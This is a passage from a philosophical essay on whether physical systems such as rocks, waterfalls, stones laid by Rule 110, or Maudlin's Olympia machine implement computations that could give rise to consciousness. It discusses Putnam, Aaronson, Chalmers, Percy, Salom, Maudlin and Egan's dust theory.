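Another complaint about Putnam's rock is that the computation comes entirely from the labels. Nobody can decide that A should mean "a or c" without already knowing that the program goes A, B, A, B. If nobody knows the program's outcome, someone has to run the program elsewhere before writing the labels.

Aaronson makes this point with chess and Niagara Falls in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). To get chess moves out of the waterfall, you would need a procedure for turning a board position into a starting state of the water and the final state back into a good move. Aaronson conjectures that any such procedure could be replaced by one that plays equally well, with similar time and memory, without using the waterfall. Proving this would require a good deal of detail about the physics of waterfalls.

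Complexity theorists run into the same problem. To show that problem X is at least as hard as problem Y, they show how to solve Y using a machine that solves X. If the procedure for using the machine could solve Y by itself, they would learn nothing about X. So they require a weaker procedure, such as one with very little memory. Aaronson suggests the same standard for waterfalls, requiring that a device too weak to play chess be able to translate between water and chess.

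Aaronson's standard improves on asking for "simple" labels, because there is no agreed measure of simplicity. dfranke's complaint about the length of physical definitions has the same problem. Chalmers also refused to reject Putnam's labels merely for being unnatural, because having a mind should be an objective matter and nobody has an objective test for naturalness. But Aaronson's standard has its own weakness. Complexity theory is about infinite families of problems, and any single finite task counts as easy because a big enough table could store the answers. This is true of a human life and, as Aaronson grants, even of perfect chess on an ordinary board, which would take perhaps 10⁶⁰ steps.

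A more serious problem is that a computer could have a mind even if it is useless to us. Only someone who wants to get answers out of the rock needs to work out the labels. If the right labelling exists as a mathematical fact, even if nobody works it out, a critic can say that the rock runs the program with no one reading it. A computationalist who replies that the labels are too hard to find has to explain why experience should depend on how hard something is to decode. The counterfactual test avoids this problem because it is about what the rock itself would do.

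But counterfactual tests need some limit on labels too. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) discuss artificial neural networks, in which researchers can alter any part and watch what happens. On their account, a network implements an algorithm if changing the network has the same effects as the corresponding change to the algorithm. They report a theorem by Sutter and colleagues that if any mapping between network and algorithm is allowed, a network that solves a task implements every algorithm for that task, provided it is large enough and its layers lose almost no information. Sutter and colleagues knew these mappings existed but found them very hard to construct in practice.

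Geiger and colleagues are willing to call this implementation, but they think most such implementations explain very little. You can use a simple mapping that works across many cases to predict what the network will do with a new input, but you probably can't do that with a contrived one. That gives engineers a good reason to prefer simple mappings. It doesn't help much with consciousness, because the usefulness of an explanation depends on who wants it, and whether the student is bored shouldn't depend on that.

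### Several programs at once

Even if these tests exclude rocks and walls, ordinary devices still run more than one program. Percy (2024), in *Are algorithms always arbitrary?*, describes a device with two inputs and two outputs. If you read only one output, the device computes whether exactly one input is 1. If you read only the other, it computes whether both are. If you read both, it adds two one-digit binary numbers, though nothing inside it has changed.

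People choose which outputs to read, what the states mean, and where the system stops and its surroundings begin. Percy considers all three choices arbitrary. Computationalists want to hold that the program makes a causal difference, that the material doesn't matter, and that only some objects have minds. Percy argues that every current way of dealing with the arbitrary choices weakens at least one of these claims.

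For example, a theorist could define the boundary physically, by saying that a conscious system must be held together by quantum entanglement. Whether a system is conscious would then depend partly on what it is made of. Or the theorist could accept every possible boundary. A person's program would then be running in the person, in the person plus a nearby river, and in countless other combinations, so minds would be almost everywhere. Percy doesn't think this refutes computationalism. Computationalists haven't yet specified a program for consciousness in enough detail for anyone to check where it is running, and Percy ends by recommending that they accept the existence of a great many minds.

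Two papers from 2026 draw opposite conclusions from this sort of example. Bishop and Nasuto argue that because physics doesn't settle which program a device is running, computation is only a description that observers apply, and consciousness must depend on something else (they favour metabolism). In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, Ma and Kanai agree that labels are up to the observer, who could read the same changing voltage as Beethoven's Fifth or as share prices. But they say this shows only that a single history doesn't determine the program. A real mechanism has a space of possible histories, which people can explore by interfering with it, and its parts constrain one another in the same way under any relabelling.

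The man's desert runs Rule 110 if a stone means 1 and bare sand means 0. If he swapped those labels, it would be running Rule 137 without his moving a stone. Each place would still depend in the same way on the same three places above it. So Rule 110 and Rule 137 are two names for one pattern of dependence, as with dfranke's AND and OR gates.

Percy's adder is a harder case, because ignoring an output is not a relabelling. Ma and Kanai concede that scientists have to choose which variables to study, though they think experiments can constrain the choice. Still, Bishop and Nasuto need much more than an adder with three descriptions for their argument against computationalism, which Bishop calls "Dancing with Pixies". It relies on the claim that rocks, clouds and rivers run any program you like. Chalmers readily accepted that most systems run several programs, and pointed out that this is a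 problem only if every system runs every program.

### The stones again

The man's stones have a much stronger claim to be running a program than Putnam's rock does. *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (2025) observes that when people build a computer, they choose how to decode its states before it starts. The man did this with his stones, but Putnam's labels can be assigned only after the rock has passed through its states. The rock will pass through new states tomorrow, and today's labels won't cover any of them.

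*A Behavioural Foundation for Natural Computing and a Programmability Test* (2013) proposes testing whether anyone can change an object's behaviour by changing its inputs. A rock fails this test, but the man's desert passes easily because he can program it by changing the first row. The desert also has the separate parts that Chalmers asks for, since each column of places is its own strip of desert. Reading a stone as a 1 takes no calculation, and for any long program, working out the first row with Cook's recipe takes far less work than laying the rows that follow.

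If the wind scattered the stones instead, the chance of it laying the five rows that follow a lone stone under Rule 110, in a patch six places wide, would be 1 in 2³⁰, or about one in a billion. In an infinite desert this would happen infinitely often, and so would every longer run, including the student's entire lecture. The encoding would be as simple as the man's, but the wind wouldn't be following the rule. If a stone in the first row had landed somewhere else, the row below would have been the same. Directions to the right patch would also be about as long as the computation, because picking out one patch in a billion takes about thirty binary digits and the five rows contain thirty places.

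The reverse can happen as well. Suppose the man tosses a coin for every place and swaps stone and bare sand whenever it comes up heads, keeping a list of the tosses. To anyone without the list, his rows look like the work of the wind, and the list is as long as the computation. Yet he is still following Rule 110, and changing the first row would still change the later ones. He needs the list to read his last row before he can lay the next, so the list is part of his machine, and stones and list together have a simple encoding. Nothing in the hot iron uses an observer's labels to settle which way an atom flips. (A machine doesn't always need its own key, though. With homomorphic encryption, a computer can calculate with encrypted data that it has no means of reading.)

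Percy briefly considers someone drawing a Turing machine in sand, and objects that the drawing depends on meanings supplied by an outside observer and is not "mechanistically causal". This is right about the sand, which can't draw its own next step. But Chalmers argued, in discussing Searle's Chinese room, that having a person move the marks doesn't remove the causal relations between them. The same is true if dfranke's robot lays the stones, and the robot only has to detect whether a stone is there, without attaching any meaning to it.

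The stones run Rule 110 by any reasonable test. It is less clear that they also run the physics program, because Chalmers requires each part of a program to have its own physical region. Cook's construction keeps rewriting its string further along, so a particle's record doesn't stay in one strip of desert. Ordinary computers have a similar problem, since they move data to wherever there is free memory. Chalmers suggests a two-stage definition, in which the hardware runs one program by the strict test and that program is suitably related to the one you care about. He leaves the meaning of "suitably" for later. In the desert, the relation has to go through gliders, a cyclic tag system and a Turing machine to connect Rule 110 to a single particle in the student's brain.

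## Would a mind depend on laying the stones or on the pattern they leave?

The man lays each new row below the last and leaves the old ones where they are, so the whole history of the student's universe stays on the ground. Suppose the stones do produce the student's boredom. It could belong to the laying of the stones, to the newest row or to the whole pattern. Which of these it belongs to would affect whether the boredom is still there while the man rests for a million years.

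### A million years' rest

If experience depends on laying the stones, the student feels nothing while the laying is paused and can't notice the gap, just as the student can't notice how slowly the stones are laid. In *Computation and Consciousness*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin (1989) imagined a machine that runs one cycle every thousand years and lies in scattered pieces for the other 999. Maudlin found it very odd that such a machine could have an experience, but saw no way to turn that oddness into an objection.

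The newest row alone is a poor candidate for the pattern a mind depends on. If it were enough, the student would be having some experience for the whole million years, and it is hard to say which experience. With Cook's construction, one step of the simulated physics takes a huge number of rows, so in most rows the universe is partway through an update, with some particles moved and others not.

If experience belongs to the whole pattern, it makes no difference whether the man rests, but it might matter whether he removes old rows. He needs only the last row to lay the next, so he could clear away all the others without changing the student's future. Anyone who thinks the old rows still contain the boredom the student felt this morning has to explain what happens to that boredom when the man picks up the stones.

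### A wooden machine in the sand

In *The hard problem and the measurement problem* (2020), the physicist Igor Salom used a desert much like the comic's to ask what computing adds to a pattern. A wooden machine moves across the sand, reading and writing Xs and Os to simulate an android called Data, after the *Star Trek* character. Data is strolling contentedly when a door slams on his finger. In a footnote, Salom offers to replace the machine with a warehouse worker who follows a table of instructions, which is more or less the situation in the comic.

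At first the machine overwrites its symbols. Salom then has it write each new state one row below the last, so the sand holds a complete record. After an hour of Data's time, someone moves the machine back to the first row without smoothing the sand and restarts it. It makes the same movements as before, but every symbol it would write is already there. Does Data hurt his finger a second time?

If Data feels pain when the machine only touches old symbols and turns its gears, then a blind man running his fingers along the rows should hurt him too, which Salom calls magic. If experience instead requires the sand to move, then a simpler machine that copies each symbol from the old log into a fresh row should be enough, because it moves the sand in the same way as a machine that works everything out again.

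Salom concludes that the copying machine must produce the same experiences as the computing one, and calls the result a no-go theorem. If classical physics is enough to explain consciousness, a human brain is no more able to produce experience than the act of writing out a certain enormous number.

The argument from a brain to a number relies on several other premises. Beings that behave alike must have the same level of experience. An ordinary computer must be able to control an android that behaves like a person, and to simulate the android's body and surroundings. Experience must happen at the same time as the activity that produces it, and identical runs must produce identical experiences. The computer's speed and material must not affect the experience.

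Salom then considers accepting the result. If writing a number produces experience, it would be wrong to write some numbers, and there would be a kind of duty to write others as often as possible. It would also be impossible to say how many times Data had hurt his finger. A lamp to the left of the digits lights them up one after another, which copies the number into reflected light. If the lamp changes colour slightly, it makes another copy, but it is unclear how big the change has to be. The alternative is that neither the number nor the brain produces any experience, which Salom thinks we can each refute by introspection. Calling experience an illusion doesn't help, because an illusion of pain still differs from an illusion of ice cream.

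So Salom rejects the starting assumption that classical physics is enough. Salom proposes keeping the laws of quantum mechanics unchanged but treating subjective experience as something basic that nobody could derive from an outside description of the world.

This conclusion doesn't follow as easily as Salom suggests, because other premises are easier to give up. Supporters of integrated information theory deny that mathematically equivalent computers are equally conscious, and they don't need quantum mechanics to do it, though Salom has "no idea" how anyone could plausibly deny this. Quantum mechanics doesn't obviously defeat the argument either, since stones can simulate quantum physics too. Salom thinks the argument fails at the step from a real android to a simulated one, but someone who believes in classical physics can also say that a simulation isn't enough, as Godfrey-Smith does.

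### What the copyist leaves out

The move from computing to copying is the most doubtful step. Salom defends it by saying that "computing" is only our name for what happens, and that in classical physics there is nothing on the beach except moving sand and wood. But what the wooden machine would do with a different row is also a fact about the wood, because it depends on how the gears fit together. Similarly, a bridge can be strong enough to carry a lorry that never crosses it.

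The desert has a small example. Suppose the man has laid 111 and is about to lay the next row by Rule 110, while a copyist beside him has the old log to work from. Both lay 1101. Then somebody takes the middle stone out of 111 before they start, leaving 101:

| Row above | The man following the rule lays | The copyist lays |
|---|---|---|
| 111 | 1101 | 1101 |
| 101 | 1111 | 1101 |

The copyist doesn't respond to the row above. He takes each row from the matching row in the old log, so his new rows have no effect on one another, whereas each row laid by the man following the rule helps to cause the next. This difference matters even if nobody ever disturbs a stone. If a mind needs its earlier states to cause its later ones, the copyist's desert doesn't contain a mind, though the log he is copying may record one.

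Salom describes a series of hybrid machines, each a little more like a copier than the last, and argues that no single change could make the difference between experience and none. But small changes can add up, as when a man goes bald by losing one hair at a time, though no single loss makes him bald.

Salom's problem with the lamp also disappears for anyone who insists on computing. Light bouncing off one row doesn't work out the next.

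### The machinery that never moves

Maudlin had already found a harder case, a machine that copies almost everything but would still have responded correctly to any change. In his argument, he gave no weight to his own intuition that windmills and old beer cans couldn't be conscious.

Maudlin begins with a computer called Klara, which stores its data in a line of water troughs. A full trough is a 1 and an empty trough is a 0. He supposes that one particular run of a program is enough to produce a toothache. Since he knows in advance the order in which Klara will visit the troughs, he can line them up in that order. If Klara visits one twice, he adds a second trough and connects the two with a pipe, so that they always hold the same amount of water.

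Now he can replace Klara with a mechanical arm that travels from left to right, filling some troughs and draining others. It makes all the right changes in the right order, but it would do the same thing whatever the troughs contained, so it isn't running the program.

To fix this, Maudlin puts a float in each trough and connects it by a chain to a spare copy of Klara. Each copy is ready to take over from that point in the run, but a block of wood jams its gears. The float moves only if the trough's contents differ from what they were in the original run. If it moves, the chain pulls out the block, that copy takes over, and the arm stops. Maudlin calls the whole machine Olympia. Olympia would respond correctly whatever the troughs contained, so it is running the program. But in the run that is supposed to produce the toothache, only the arm does anything, and every copy of Klara stays idle.

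The man could do the same with stones, copying each row from the log after checking that the row above matches it. If he finds 101 where the log has 111, he stops copying and works out 1111 from the rule. He therefore meets Chalmers's basic demand for the right counterfactual behaviour. Suppose he forgets Rule 110 midway through the lecture. No row ever differs from the log, so he goes on laying the same stones in the same way and never notices that he has forgotten. If the student's boredom depends on the program, it ended when the man forgot the rule.

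In Maudlin's version, the chains rust until they would snap if a float pulled them. The toothache then stops, even though the machine runs just as before. You could get the same effect by hanging a thin piece of metal between the teeth of the motionless gears, where it would jam them if they ever turned.

Maudlin concludes that three claims can't all be true. The first, computationalism, is that running the right program is enough for an experience. The second is that a system must perform some non-trivial computation to have an experience. The third is that an experience depends only on the physical activity going on at the time. Maudlin keeps the third and rejects the first.

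Maudlin uses a pinball table to answer the objection that a difference in what would have happened is itself a difference in physical activity. If you remove some pins that the ball never touches, it rolls along the same path for the same reasons, although a ball launched differently would now go somewhere else. He also imagines two recordings of a brain in which every neuron fires identically, but before the second, someone cut a connection that neither episode used. According to the computationalist, the person might have been conscious the first time and not the second.

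This is a different problem from Putnam's rock. *Computation, consciousness, and "computation and consciousness"* (2018) points out that Maudlin assumes counterfactual requirements can block the conclusion that everything runs every program. He objects to what those requirements then imply about consciousness.

### Can the idle parts matter?

The most direct reply is to accept that the inactive parts matter. In a mailing-list post, *Re: Implementation*, Maloney (1999) argued that a computation depends on the entire physical structure, including the inactive parts, because they help determine which program it is. Marchal, another member of the list, asked how a block that does nothing could be necessary for an experience. Maloney's answer explains why changing the inactive parts changes the program, but not why it should change an experience such as a toothache.

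*The Causal History of Computational Activity* (1991) denies that Olympia is computing, because in a real computation the input actively causes what the machine does. This requirement applies well to the desert. The row above causes what the man lays when he follows the rule, but not what the plain copyist lays. The careful copyist is a less clear case, since he looks at the row above before he copies, and the match is part of the reason he goes on. Maudlin might not disagree much, since he ends by suggesting that the activity itself has to support the structure of the program. The dispute is therefore partly about whether to count this as part of computation or as an extra condition.

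Hardcastle (1993), in *Conscious Computations*, compares the toothache program to multiplication. Suppose a machine can multiply any two numbers but only receives pairs that include a zero. Its answer is always zero, and the parts that would handle other numbers never move. By Maudlin's reasoning, there could be no computational theory of multiplication, which is absurd. Hardcastle resolves this by distinguishing a single calculation, which depends only on what happens at the time, from running a program, which also depends on what would have happened.

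This view has consequences that are hard to accept. Hardcastle accepts that the arm alone has the toothache, although it isn't a conscious system, and that leaves blown for a moment into the pattern of someone's brain state would have that person's experience. The copyist would then produce the student's boredom too, and so would wind that happened to scatter stones in the right pattern. If Bishop is right that ordinary objects go through the trace of any program's run, rocks also have toothaches. The comparison with multiplication is weaker than it looks, because whether something hurts shouldn't depend on how we choose to describe it, even if whether a machine "really" multiplied may.

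Klein (2008), in *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem*, tries to make the idle machinery unnecessary by arguing that the activity of computing depends entirely on changes in the intrinsic properties of the material that does it. In the desert, this would presumably mean looking at the man applying the rule and ignoring any spare rule-follower waiting nearby. *Olympia and Other O-Machines* grants that Olympia computes but classes her with Turing's O-machines rather than ordinary Turing machines. O-machines are imaginary computers that can consult an "oracle" for answers they haven't worked out. Arguments that a Turing machine could have a mind would then not apply to her.

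Maudlin's argument counts more against the comic's footnote than against the idea that the stones could be conscious. He allows that a brain made of silicon or water pipes might be conscious if its parts affected one another as a brain's do. On his view, the man's desert might be conscious too, but not merely because it is running the right program.

### Patterns that nobody lays

Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994) explores the opposite view. Its hero, Paul Durham, experiments on a simulated copy of himself. The computer jumps ahead ten seconds and then calculates the moments in between in reverse order, and the copy notices nothing. Durham decides that neither the order nor the location of the states matters, so a mind's states could be scattered through space and time like dust and still make up a life. A commenter on the LessWrong discussion *Getting over dust theory* asked why,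 if the world is just a succession of states, they should have to occur one after another in the same place.

In the comic, the man could lay the rows in any order and miles apart, and the student would never know. He wouldn't have to lay them at all if the right stones were already lying somewhere.

The web page *Dust* objects that nobody can calculate the copy's final state, with its memories of the past ten seconds, without first calculating the states that produced those memories. In *The Dust Theory* (2007), a page of answers to readers, Egan agrees that skipping those earlier states is almost certainly impossible. He says that Durham could have calculated them in a disguised form first. A reader told him about Hashlife, an algorithm that can sometimes skip huge numbers of steps in the Game of Life, a cellular automaton, but Egan doubted that it would help with a human body. He also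 concedes that the experiments prove nothing, because the copy's final memories would be the same whatever happened.

Some readers told Egan that a series of states could be conscious only if each state caused the next. He replied that, in the dust theory, causality is only correlation between states. On this point the theory differs from the example of 111 and 101. The man and the copyist leave identical rows, so if causality is only the correlations in those rows, there is no difference between the two. Someone who thinks that the man's rows cause one another and the copyist's don't has no reason to accept the dust theory.

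Egan doesn't take the theory very seriously, though he hasn't heard a purely logical refutation that convinced him. His own objection is that our universe is too orderly. Suppose 20 places in a row describe the lecture room and the rest describe the student's brain. For any given state of the brain, there are 2²⁰ (about a million) ways to arrange the other 20 places, and at most one matches the room that the laws of physics predict. If every arrangement exists and counts equally, the student should expect the room to dissolve into nonsense at any moment, but it doesn't. A defender could give simpler arrangements more weight, but the theory provides no weights, and choosing them because they give the right answer wouldn't explain anything.

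On LessWrong, the post *The conscious tape* asks, much as dfranke did, whether the result of a computation matters or the process. If only the result matters, a tape with the result written on it should be conscious, even though nothing on it ever changes. But the post also argues that a purely computational analysis doesn't allow for a difference in consciousness between two processes with the same result. One commenter was willing to call a tape conscious if it held the entire history of the computation. Another replied that a full record of a program's run isn't the program, but that a machine replaying the record would restore the consciousness. By that standard, the copyist's work would be conscious, though the old rows alone are not.

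Another commenter asked whether we would have a duty to switch on a dormant machine with a mind in it. Its starting state and the number of steps, N, determine its state after N steps, so perhaps it would be enough to write down the starting state and count. The man in the desert could then lay one row and count aloud forever. Somebody replied by asking whether it would be enough to start a stopwatch for a patient in a coma and say that the patient is well. The comparison isn't perfect, since a patient who wakes up can respond to the world and the machine had no inputs, but it shows the problem with counting. The starting row and the number determine what the student would feel if somebody laid the rows, but we would need a further argument to conclude that the student feels it even if nobody does.
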